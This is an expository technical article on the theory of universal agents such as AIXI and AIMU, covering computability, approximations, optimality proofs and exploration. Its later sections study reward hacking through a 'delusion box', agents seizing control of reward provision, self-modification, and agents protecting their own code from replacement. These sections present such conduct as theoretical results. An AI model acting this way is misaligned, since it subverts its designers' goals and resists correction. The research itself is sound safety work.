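Some incomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. Leike and Hutter rank agents using the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts problems by the oracle, if any, that a computer would need to solve them. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any program will ever stop. Problems at level Δ₁ need no oracle. Level Δ₂, which includes AIMU, contains the limit-computable problems, which a computer with a halting oracle could solve. Levels Δ₃ and Δ₄ require stronger oracles, which solve the halting problem for machines that already have oracles.

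For an endless, discounted future, Leike and Hutter establish these upper limits:

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a margin ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU, if μ's probabilities add up to 1 and the discount is computable | Δ₂ (limit computable) | Δ₁ (computable) |
| AIXI with the recursive value | Δ₃ | Δ₂ (limit computable) |
| AIXI with the written-out value | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

AIXI's recursive form stands one level above AIMU because of how a computer must approximate ξ. A program can calculate AIMU's values to any required accuracy, so it can treat two actions as tied until the calculation separates them. For AIXI, the updated probabilities are ratios of two numbers that a computer can only approximate from below. Estimates of such a ratio can move up or down, and the computer has no way to bound their error. If two actions have exactly the same value, the order of their estimates may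 keep switching forever, so the program may never settle on an action. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids this problem because it doesn't need to detect exact ties.

The written-out form adds a level because it counts only the rewards in futures that never end, and a computer would need further help from an oracle to establish that a future never ends. For some choices of U, even a nearly optimal agent of this kind is not limit computable.

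These results correct Hutter's 2012 claim that AIXI's actions are limit computable through the one-line equation, given any finite lifetime. In their abstract, Leike and Hutter state without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but their theorems are more limited. They rule out limit computability for the written-out form with certain universal machines. For the exact recursive form, they prove only that it is not computable and lies no higher than Δ₃.

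Leike and Hutter think any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. The nearly optimal recursive AIXI meets this requirement. They add that the margin ε can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older, so accepting it sacrifices little.

But the requirement is weak. Hutter had already called the convergence extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

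### AIXItl

Hutter's first answer to the problem was AIXItl, a computable agent he designed to do at least as well as any program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle. He had initially considered restricting ξ to environments that a program can compute within such limits. The resulting agent would outperform every brute-force planner with similar limits, but he found this uninteresting because a brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly.

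AIXItl searches over policies instead. Every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and in each cycle AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program could always be selected by overestimating its reward, so Hutter admits only programs with a formal proof that their estimates never exceed the true value under ξ. AIXItl finds these proofs before its first cycle by generating every string up to a chosen length and checking whether it is a valid proof. If an admitted program doesn't answer within t steps, its estimate for that cycle is zero.

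Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. For programs of 100 bits, that means about 10³⁰ runs per action, and Hutter expects the search for proofs to take much longer. AIXItl also ignores any program that acts well but has no short proof of its estimates, so the guarantee doesn't cover such programs. A different program may take control in each cycle, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game halfway through. He later described AIXItl as still computationally intractable.

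### Monte Carlo AIXI

Researchers could approximate AIXI by brute force for very small problems, such as repeated games with two players and two moves each. Veness, Ng and colleagues wrote in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) that, until then, it had been unclear whether the theory could lead to useful algorithms for anything larger. They claimed the first computationally feasible approximation, later known as MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces both halves of AIXI's definition.

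For planning, Veness and colleagues replace the full expectimax tree with a Monte Carlo search, which samples possible futures from the agent's current model, sampling the promising branches most. The search adapts UCT, a method that had recently done well in computer Go, to work on whole histories. For learning, they replace the mixture of all programs with context tree weighting, a data compression technique. It averages over models that predict the next symbol from the most recent symbols, and gives more weight to simpler models.

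The same agent learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. Hutter wrote that this success was "finally muting" the criticism that his work was only a theory. The experiments did show that combining planning with a simplicity-weighted mixture can produce a working learner. But the theorem on prediction requires a good model of the environment somewhere in the mixture, and models that look back over a short context cover far fewer environments than the full set of computable ones. The experiments are therefore evidence about MC-AIXI-CTW on small games and do not test AIXI's claim to universality. Veness and colleagues describe AIXI as a standard of optimal behaviour, comparable to the minimax principle in decision theory, and "by no means an algorithmic solution".

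## How far AIXI matches AIMU, and what its claim to universal intelligence rests on

An agent that starts without knowing μ cannot match AIMU from the first step in every environment, as the example of the two levers showed. It might still catch up later, or at least do better than other agents that don't know μ at the start. In the early 2000s Hutter proved theorems about both possibilities. In 2015 Leike and Hutter argued that none of these theorems shows that AIXI is optimal in a meaningful sense that doesn't depend on the choice of universal machine. Much of the later work changes the agent so that it explores more.

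### What AIXI learns along its own path

AIXI becomes good at forecasting its own rewards. If π is AIXI's policy, then with probability 1

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 as the history h gets longer

Here V(π, ξ, h) is the reward AIXI expects if it carries on, and V(π, μ, h) is the reward it will receive on average. Leike and Hutter take this theorem from Hutter's 2005 book and stress that it covers only the actions AIXI takes.

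The forecasts improve because the true environment never loses all its weight. After history h, that weight is w(μ) · μ(h)/ξ(h), so it could vanish only if the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) grew without limit. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter showed that the ratio's expected value at the next step never exceeds its current value. A positive quantity with this property converges to a finite number with probability 1. Other environments can also keep some weight forever, but only if their predictions along the actual history approach those of μ. Their predictions about every action the agent avoids can still be wrong.

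For example, the agent that gave up on lever B after one pull without a reward correctly forecasts its earnings from A, even if B is the better lever and AIMU would earn more.

### A first choice that cannot be undone

Unlike the choice of a lever, some choices can't be undone. Suppose there are two possible environments. In one, pressing button 0 at the first step brings a reward of 1 forever, and pressing button 1 brings 0 forever. In the other, the buttons are swapped. Later actions don't affect the reward.

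AIMU knows which environment it is in, so with γ = 0.9 its value is 10 in both. Any other agent has to press a button before it has any evidence. If it presses 0, it gets 10 in one environment and 0 in the other. If it tosses a coin, it expects 5 in each. Every policy falls at least 5 short of AIMU in at least one of the two environments. The agent learns which environment it is in from its first reward, but by then it is too late to use the information.

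Agents can also do much worse than AIMU when mistakes are reversible. Suppose a device gives a reward only when the agent enters the right 20-bit password, and a wrong guess does no harm except to use up time. Whatever order the agent guesses in, some password comes last, after about a million failures. Solomonoff's predictor, by contrast, makes at most about 20 mistakes on a sequence of bits whose complexity is 20. When it predicts a bit wrongly, it learns the right bit, which can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, whereas a wrong password rules out only itself. So no general bound on an agent's losses can grow only in proportion to K(μ), as Solomonoff's bound does.

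### Where a Bayesian agent does catch up

Since no agent succeeds in every environment, Hutter studied narrower classes of environments. He calls a policy self-optimizing for a class if its value approaches AIMU's in every environment of the class. Hutter's 2002 paper proves that if any self-optimizing policy exists for a class, the agent that maximizes value under a mixture of the environments in that class is also self-optimizing.

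The core of the proof is short. Suppose some policy falls short of AIMU by Δ(ν) in each environment ν. The mixture's best policy has the highest weighted average value, so its weighted average shortfall is no larger than that of the other policy. No shortfall is negative, so no single term in the average can exceed the total. In the true environment μ, therefore,

shortfall of the mixture's best policy ≤ (1/w(μ)) · sum over ν of w(ν) · Δ(ν)

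If every Δ(ν) shrinks to zero, so does the right-hand side. The factor 1/w(μ) is constant but can be very large. With weights of 2^(−K), it is about 10³⁰ for an environment with K = 100 bits, so the theorem guarantees convergence but not that it will happen soon.

Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and some policy visits every state infinitely often, so no mistake is permanent. A simple policy is self-optimizing here. An agent with a lifetime of m steps acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the probabilities from what it saw, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With a lifetime of a million steps, the random phase lasts 10,000 steps, or 1% of the total. Errors in the estimates shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so they also reduce the average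 reward by roughly 1%. Since this policy exists, the mixture's best policy also converges.

For a discounting agent, Hutter also needed the effective horizon, the number of future steps that carry most of the remaining weight, to grow without limit. It does so when the reward at step k has a weight of 1/k², but not under geometric discounting, where γ is fixed.

The lever example shows why the horizon matters. At γ = 0.9, the agent abandoned B after one blank, which left a weight of 3/19 on the hypothesis that B is better. If the next 1,000 steps all count in full instead, the agent would lose at most 20 × 0.3 = 6 in expected reward by pulling B twenty more times. If B is the better lever, switching to it gains 0.2 on each of the remaining 980 steps, and weighting this by 3/19 gives an expected gain of about 31. An agent whose horizon keeps growing will therefore return to B.

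The 2002 theorem does not cover AIXI itself, because the class of all computable environments includes the two with the irreversible button, and no policy is self-optimizing for both. For bandit problems, the theorem supports only the claim that an agent built for them, with a mixture of bandits and a growing horizon, converges to optimal performance. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, goes further than this, stating that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can, including in bandit problems.

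### Pareto optimality

For the full class of computable environments, Hutter proved the weaker result that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average value than AIXI, since every environment has a positive weight. But AIXI has the highest weighted average by definition.

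Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. For example, a rival to the policy "always pull A" might pull A five times and then B. Some computable environment produces the same first five observations, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the sixth pull is A and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not dominate "always pull A". Such an environment exists for any rival, because a program only has to store one finite history and one action. Even a policy of doing nothing is Pareto optimal, so the property gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

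Hutter also proved a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, which accounts for the sizes of gains and losses. If another policy beats AIXI in some environments, its weighted gains there cannot exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. From here on, values are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. A policy that loses 0.001 relative to AIXI in a 20-bit environment can gain at most about a millionth in a 10-bit environment. But a policy that loses 0.001 in the 10-bit environment could gain as much as 1 in the 20-bit one. So AIXI may perform very badly in a complex environment for the sake of a tiny advantage in a simple one.

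### The Legg–Hutter measure

Balanced Pareto optimality amounts to having the top score on a scale that Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure, written Υ (upsilon), is

Υ(π) = sum over ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν from the first step. Legg and Hutter leave out the discount factor. With γ = 0.95 an agent looks only about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks always need more. They instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Leike and Hutter use a discounted version with a slightly larger class of environments.

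Legg and Hutter compare several simple agents to illustrate their measure of intelligence, Υ. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. An agent that keeps a table of which action gave the most reward after each observation scores higher, since many environments contain regularities it can use. But it misses some easy regularities because it considers only the next reward. On a playground slide, for example, resting at the bottom gives a small reward every step, while climbing gives none at first and a much larger one on the way down. This agent stays at the bottom except when it moves at random. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs, and its Υ is generally higher.

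The measure weights environments by their complexity, not their difficulty. A very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward is easy, since any policy succeeds in it. Legg and Hutter still give it a low weight because they want to reward agents for preferring simple hypotheses about the world.

They also distinguish intelligence from success. In one of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets each note by answering "yes", but will be shot for answering "yes" to the thirteenth. After twelve rounds, "yes" is the intelligent answer, even though it is fatal. Legg and Hutter could similarly defend AIXI's failure in one of the two button environments as bad luck after a reasonable choice, but they would need an independent reason to regard AIXI's weights as reasonable.

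AIXI has the highest possible Υ by definition, because the sum that defines Υ(π) is V(π, ξ), the policy's value under the universal mixture, and AIXI is the policy that maximizes it. Legg and Hutter say they derived Υ from Hutter's earlier ranking of agents, which he built to reflect AIXI's equations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence in this sense. The claim is correct, but it is evidence of AIXI's intelligence only for someone who already accepts Υ as the right measure.

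One objection is that nobody can calculate Υ. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that it is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter had replied that a definition and a test have different purposes. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, even though they can check for only some regularities. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, there is no special reason to use the weights 2^(−K), and other weights would rank agents differently.

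### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter accept the preference for simple environments and ask how much the choice of universal machine matters. They start from the lemma that a universal mixture remains universal if its weight is reduced and the remaining weight is given to any single environment in the class, since every environment keeps some positive weight.

They use this freedom to build what they call a dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy, such as "always pull A". Now define a punishing environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ as long as the agent follows that policy. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. The new prior combines the two:

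ξ′ = ½ · (punishing environment) + (ε/2) · ξ

With ε = 0.01, the punishing environment has about 99% of the total weight and the original mixture about 1%.

As long as the agent pulls A, both parts of ξ′ predict the same observations with the same probabilities, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 99% and 1%. If the agent pulls B, the punishing environment gives it nothing, and the original mixture, which has only 1% of the weight, gives it a value of at most 1. Pulling B is therefore worth less than 0.01, while pulling A is worth about 0.5, so AIXI keeps pulling A. It would switch only if its expected value from A fell to about 0.01 or less.

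Pulling B once would show whether the punishing environment is real. But by AIXI's weights, that pull has a 99% chance of eliminating all future reward, so AIXI never tries it. Its behaviour is rational given the prior and its predictions are perfect, but no amount of experience with lever A can correct the mistake.

The same construction works for any computable policy that keeps earning some reward. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter point out that any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, is vulnerable in an environment that reacts to its actions if its prior can be arbitrary. An exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon, where the agent recovers regardless of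 its prior.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps, Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior". The universal machine that defines this prior uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's first m actions. The agent's average lifetime reward over all programs then does not depend on what it does. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

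### How the choice of machine changes the scores

Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to derive three results that show how little Υ constrains. Each result holds for any margin ε above zero.

- AIXI can score within ε of the minimum. Choose a computable policy that does almost as badly as possible on Υ. One always exists, because a program can store the worst policy's actions for the first few thousand steps, and discounting makes the rest negligible. Then give AIXI a dogmatic prior that holds it to this policy.
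- A fixed AIXI can score below ε on a measure whose maximum is above 1 − ε. Whatever AIXI's first action is, put nearly all the measure's weight on an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and every other action leads to a reward of 1 forever.
- Any computable policy can score within ε of the maximum, including one that does nothing. Under a prior that is dogmatic about doing nothing, the best agent also does nothing for as long as discounting leaves anything at stake.

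The last result is weaker than it sounds. Doing nothing scores close to the best possible under that machine, but the best score may be low because the prior makes punishment for acting likely. Still, Υ can rank two agents only after someone has chosen a machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory", since AIXI with machine U is the most intelligent agent when intelligence is measured with that same machine.

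In pure prediction, by contrast, changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it predicts, so the evidence eventually outweighs a bad prior. An agent chooses which evidence to collect, so a bad prior can lead it to avoid the evidence it needs.

### Is there a natural machine?

One objection is that nobody would use a machine rigged in this way. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and hope the examples will help researchers define a natural one. They cite a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who searched for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, and proved that none exists.

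Another option is to start from an ordinary reference machine and accept another machine only if each can imitate the other with a short program. This rules out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because Leike and Hutter's bound on the length of one of the two programs grows with the lifetime m. But it does little to exclude the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the reference machine. The program that lets the reference machine imitate the dogmatic one mainly has to describe the reference machine, the policy and ε, and "always pull A" is a very short policy. A limit strict enough to exclude this machine would exclude many harmless ones too. Leike and Hutter add that the test only moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the reference machine.

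These results show that no theorem rules out AIXI behaving stupidly on a machine based on an ordinary programming language, though they don't show that it would. A milder version of the problem can arise even with ordinary weights, as in the example of the levers.

### Exploring more than the prior recommends

According to Meulemans and colleagues, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in any computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. One response has been to keep the universal mixture but change how the agent uses it.

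BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent. Its shortfall from AIMU, averaged over time, goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine defines the prior. This property is called weak asymptotic optimality. An agent with this property can forever keep making tests that lose reward, provided they become rare enough.

Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied optimistic agents, which act as if the most favourable hypothesis still consistent with the evidence were true. Such an agent would treat lever B as the good kind until the evidence ruled that out. The threat of punishment in a dogmatic prior would not deter it, because the punishing environment is never the most favourable hypothesis.

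Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. With a weight of 3/19 on the hypothesis that B is the better lever, the agent goes back to B after about one draw in six. Pulling A doesn't change that weight, so the agent will eventually return to B. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the original mixture, and eventually one of these draws leads the agent to try something else. Meulemans and colleagues name Thompson sampling as a way to ease AIXI's failure to converge.

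Strong asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to go to zero, not just its average. Leike and Hutter list it as impossible, citing a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, state more precisely that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is guaranteed to end up within ε of AIMU's value for any ε below 1/4. Random exploration avoids this limit. An agent that tests lever B at scheduled times loses a fixed amount at each test, but if it instead tests with a probability of one in a thousand at each step, its expected loss at any one time is always small.

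Even strong asymptotic optimality is a limited guarantee. It sets no deadline for the agent to become optimal, and, like other comparisons that start from the history already reached, it ignores permanent damage the agent has already done. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can achieve weak asymptotic optimality by entering a trap. They also object that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. AIXI avoids such actions if its prior makes harm likely enough, which is sensible if the danger is real but disastrous if the prior is dogmatic. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good optimality criterion for general agents would be.

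### AIMU and AIXI on a grid

Aslanides compared several of these agents in a browser simulation. In the main test, the agent starts in the top left corner of a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile contains a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 on each step the agent spends there. AIMU is given the dispenser's location. The demo's version of AIXI is given the maze and the reward probability but not the location, and it starts with equal weight on every possible tile. Since the dispenser fails a quarter of the time, one step without a reward cuts a tile's weight by a factor of four relative to unvisited tiles.

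Aslanides plots the average reward of AIMU, AIXI and the optimal policy separately. AIMU can differ from the optimal policy because the simulated version plans by sampling possible futures instead of searching the whole tree. With very few samples per step, it never finds the dispenser, even though its model includes the exact location. Part of the gap between simulated agents and the ideal therefore comes from limited planning, not from ignorance of μ.

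Although Thompson sampling has a better long-run guarantee than AIXI, it did much worse at the start on this benign grid. In 50 runs from the same starting position, it never found the dispenser before step 50. Aslanides attributes its poor results to a tendency to commit for too long to a policy based on one random draw. It still did better than Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action directly and here explored by acting at random.

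The choice of prior also affected how much reward AIXI earned. Aslanides gave AIXI a second model that treats each tile as independently likely to contain a dispenser. Under this model, finding one dispenser doesn't change the probability that other tiles contain one, so the agent kept exploring after it had found the only one. It earned less than the version whose prior allowed only one dispenser. In another comparison, AIXI earned significantly less than two agents that ignore reward and seek out observations they consider improbable. Aslanides had no good explanation for this. Exact AIXI can earn less than such agents in a particular maze, but not on average over the mazes in its prior.

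These experiments use small sets of hypotheses that include the truth, in a maze where the agent can retrace its steps. They illustrate how the agents differ in the kind of environment where learning is easiest, but they cannot test how AIXI would do across all computable environments.

### Universal agents without a model of the environment

Kim and Lee recently introduced AIQI, the first agent that has been proved optimal in general environments but does not model its environment. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy. It picks the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability τ it acts at random instead. It does not simulate the environment or plan ahead.

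AIQI learns by comparing past predictions with the rewards that followed, which takes time because those rewards arrive over many steps. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the goal is for AIQI to eventually come within 0.1 of AIMU's value, on a scale from 0 to 1. By Kim and Lee's theorem, AIQI can do this if it explores on one step in a thousand, adds up rewards over 66 steps, and sorts the totals into 1,000 levels. It must also leave at least 104 steps between the totals it adds to any one record of its history, so it keeps 104 staggered records.

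With suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of AIMU's value in every environment of the class. The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the hypotheses include the correct distribution of future rewards. This condition is circular because that distribution depends on AIQI's own behaviour, and Kim and Lee can meet it only with a hypothetical oracle. They also prove that the value of AIQI's policy under the mixture ξ eventually comes close to the maximum, which AIXI attains. An agent can therefore come close to both AIXI's standard and AIMU's in the long run without representing the environment.

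Unlike Bayesian agents that model the environment, AIQI is not self-optimizing when it learns from another agent's history. Suppose its record comes from a predecessor that often opened a box but rarely took the prize inside. Opening the box was usually followed by little reward, so AIQI rates it as a poor action. An agent with a model of the environment can work out that opening the box and then taking the prize would yield a high reward.

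Kim and Lee also use their method to repair the convergence proof for Self-AIXI, the variant that predicts its own actions. They agree with an earlier criticism that the original proof, published in 2023, relied on unjustified assumptions. They add random exploration to Self-AIXI and prove that the modified agent eventually comes close to AIMU's value.

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) relies on the 2023 result to argue that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's policy and therefore has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence. Even if the 2023 proof were sound, maximal intelligence would not follow from convergence, because Υ counts reward from the first step. An agent that behaves like AIXI only after a long period of learning may already have lost much of its score.

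## What maximising reward commits these agents to

AIMU and AIXI maximise only the rewards they read off their observations. If a doctor wires the two-button box so that the lamp flashes green whenever a patient improves, the agent will help the patient only as long as that is the best way to get green flashes.

A more general agent has a utility function u, which assigns a number to a whole history instead of a single observation. A discounted sum of rewards is one such function. Another counts how often the lamp changes colour, which no fixed pair of rewards for green and red can do. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define a version of AIXI that maximises the expected value of any continuous utility function. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of a history determines the history's utility to within any chosen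 margin. Without this condition there may be no best policy. In the earlier example, where the reward grows with every step of waiting, an agent with an endless future and no discount always does better by waiting one more step, but earns nothing if it waits forever.

A utility of this kind still depends only on what the agent does and perceives, whereas many human goals also depend on things the person does not perceive. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation because she cares about something she does not directly perceive. To allow for such goals, the paper uses a reward function that is not a function of the observation history. Rewards and utilities over histories also assume that the agent has a single future history, which is no longer true if the agent can be copied.

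### Four agents and their value functions

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compare four agents that plan in the same way and want different things. At step t, each takes the action with the highest value according to a recursion close to AIXI's:

V(h) = w(t, k) · u(h) + maximum over a of { sum over o of ρ(o | h, a) · V(hao) }

Here k is the length of the history h, w(t, k) is the weight that the agent at step t puts on step k, and ρ is its prior over environments. AIXI uses ξ for ρ. The agents differ only in u and w:

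| Agent | Utility u(h) | Weight w(t, k) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | the latest reward, from 0 to 1 | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet a fixed goal, otherwise 0 | 2^(t−k) |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 at exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

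The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and the weight it gives to reaching it halves with each step, so it tries to get there quickly. The prediction-seeking agent maximises its expected number of correct predictions.

The last utility favours making ρ(h) small. Since ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that still fit the history, the agent tries to rule out as much of that weight as possible. Suppose all the remaining programs agree about what action A will produce, while action B will rule out half of their weight whatever happens. Relative to the current weight, the expected utility is −1 for A and −½ for B, so the agent takes B. If B instead split the weight 90 to 10, its expected utility would be −(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = −0.82. The agent therefore prefers experiments whose outcomes it is least able to predict.

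Each agent also has a version that knows its environment, with μ replacing ρ in the average over observations. The reward-maximising agent's version is AIMU. The prediction-seeking agent still predicts with ρ, because if it used μ, its only errors would be due to chance. Ring and Orseau expected the learning agents to converge to these versions. Orseau's 2010 result shows that AIXI can fail to do so, so Ring and Orseau's arguments about agents that know μ do not automatically apply to agents that learn.

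### Agents that can alter their own observations

Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment, which they call the inner environment. Each of the agent's actions consists of an ordinary action and a small program d. The inner environment responds to the ordinary action with an observation, and the box applies d to that observation before the agent sees it. At first d leaves observations unchanged. The inner environment has no access to d, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to give the box's existence whatever probability the argument requires. They present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments", a looser standard than theorems and proofs.

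The reward-maximizing agent programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. With lever B from the earlier examples and γ = 0.9, AIMU's value is 7 if it pulls the lever and 10 if it uses the box.

AIXI assigns some probability P to the box existing. If full reward counts as 1, using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the average reward available without the box in a world that contains one. This upper bound assumes perfect rewards in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 77% for r̄ = 0.7. If lever B is the only source of reward besides the box in either kind of world, P only has to exceed 70%.

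The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence to use the box. Suppose three observations in a row would satisfy its goal, and producing them without the box takes ten steps. Faking them with the box is worth about P/8 and producing them without it is worth 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box as soon as P exceeds 1/128.

The prediction-seeking agent does best in a world that is easy to predict, and the box can supply one. Suppose the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and all environments with a box together have a weight of 2⁻²⁰. Like Solomonoff's predictor, the agent needs only about 20 errors to become convinced that there is a box, long before it can predict the rest of the world. It then programs the box to print something monotonous.

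Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It can already compute what its own program d will print, so it learns nothing from those observations, but it can still learn from the inner environment. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that an agent can fake a reward but can't fake knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put in. He suspected, but wasn't certain, that knowledge-seeking is the only non-trivial utility function that can't be faked in this way. Ring and Orseau's argument covers the version of the agent that knows the true environment μ, but their discussion extends the conclusion to the version that has to learn it.

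"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" compares the reward-maximising agent in the delusion box to a human drug user, except that the agent can still think clearly. It needs to overwrite only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation intact. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer perceive their real environment.

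AIXI in the box predicts its rewards correctly and gets the maximum, so its reasoning is not at fault. The problem lies in the link between the reward and what the designers meant it to stand for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that giving better rewards does not solve this problem. If a large reward follows whenever the patient improves, the evidence fits both the hypothesis that the doctor wanted the improvement and the hypothesis that the doctor wanted the reward to be sent. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, and an agent that accepts it has reason to take control of sending the reward. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, notes that Hutter had himself discussed agents that corrupt the source of their rewards.

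A different utility function might help. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from the history and then compute utility from the model. An agent that values the patient's health in its model gains nothing from a fake green flash, because the model includes the box and still represents the patient as ill. However, the designers must specify "patient" and "health" before anyone knows what the learned model will look like, in terms that the agent can match to structures inside it. The utility is also only as good as the model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but points out that inaccurate models cause simpler disasters even without a delusion box, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

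### Agents that can change or lose their own code

The agents discussed so far could alter their observations but not their own programs. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the agent rewrite its program, which the environment can read but not change. They introduce the Simpleton Gambit, an offer of very high reward if the agent turns itself into a program that can only repeat some default action. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *Simpleton Gambit* argues that a utility maximizer accepts, since no other option gives as much reward.

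For example, suppose a genuine offer pays 1 at every step forever, while a false one pays nothing. With lever B available and γ = 0.9, the agent accepts if it gives the offer more than a 70% chance of being genuine. At 80%, it expects a discounted total of 8 from accepting and 7 from lever B, so it accepts despite a one in five chance of earning nothing and being unable to do anything about it.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) identifies two conditions under which the ability to self-modify does no harm. The agent must foresee what a modification will do and judge the resulting future by its current utility function. An agent that fails the second condition can give itself a utility function that is always at its maximum and then do nothing. Meeting these conditions does not protect against the delusion box, which leaves the agent's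 utility function unchanged and alters only the observations that go into it. A reward-maximising agent therefore approves of the box by its current standards.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau go further and let the environment write the agent's code as well as read it. The code sits inside the environment, but an infinitely fast outside device runs it. Each observation now includes the code that will act next, and the value of an action becomes

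V(h, a) = sum over o of ρ(o | h, a) · [ w(t, k) · u(hao) + V(hao, c(hao)) ]

where k is now the length of hao, c is the code returned in o, and c(hao) is the action that this code would take. The maximum over later actions has disappeared because the agent can't count on being the one who chooses them. The utility u is still the original one, so the formula meets both of Everitt's conditions. The setting leaves the agent's record of the past alone; Orseau and Ring treat altered memory in a separate paper.

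For comparison, Ring and Orseau add a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its code is the original code and 0 otherwise. They argue that it will stop exploring in some environments. If action 0 repeatedly leads to the agent's deletion for one step, the agent eventually stops trying action 0 for good, so it will not notice if the action later becomes harmless.

They then argue that AIMU with a delusion box behaves exactly like a survival agent that also knows μ. The argument assumes that the environment can replace AIMU with only one other program, a simpleton that sets the box to show a reward of 0. It also assumes that real information can still reach the agent while the box fakes the reward. AIMU can show itself a reward of 1 as long as its code is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton replaces it. Reward and survival therefore coincide at every step, and AIMU only needs to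 act in the world to protect its code.

This conclusion depends on how the simpleton behaves. If the replacement program kept the box showing 1, AIMU would lose no reward and would accept the gambit. Such an agent protects its code to the extent that the code secures reward.

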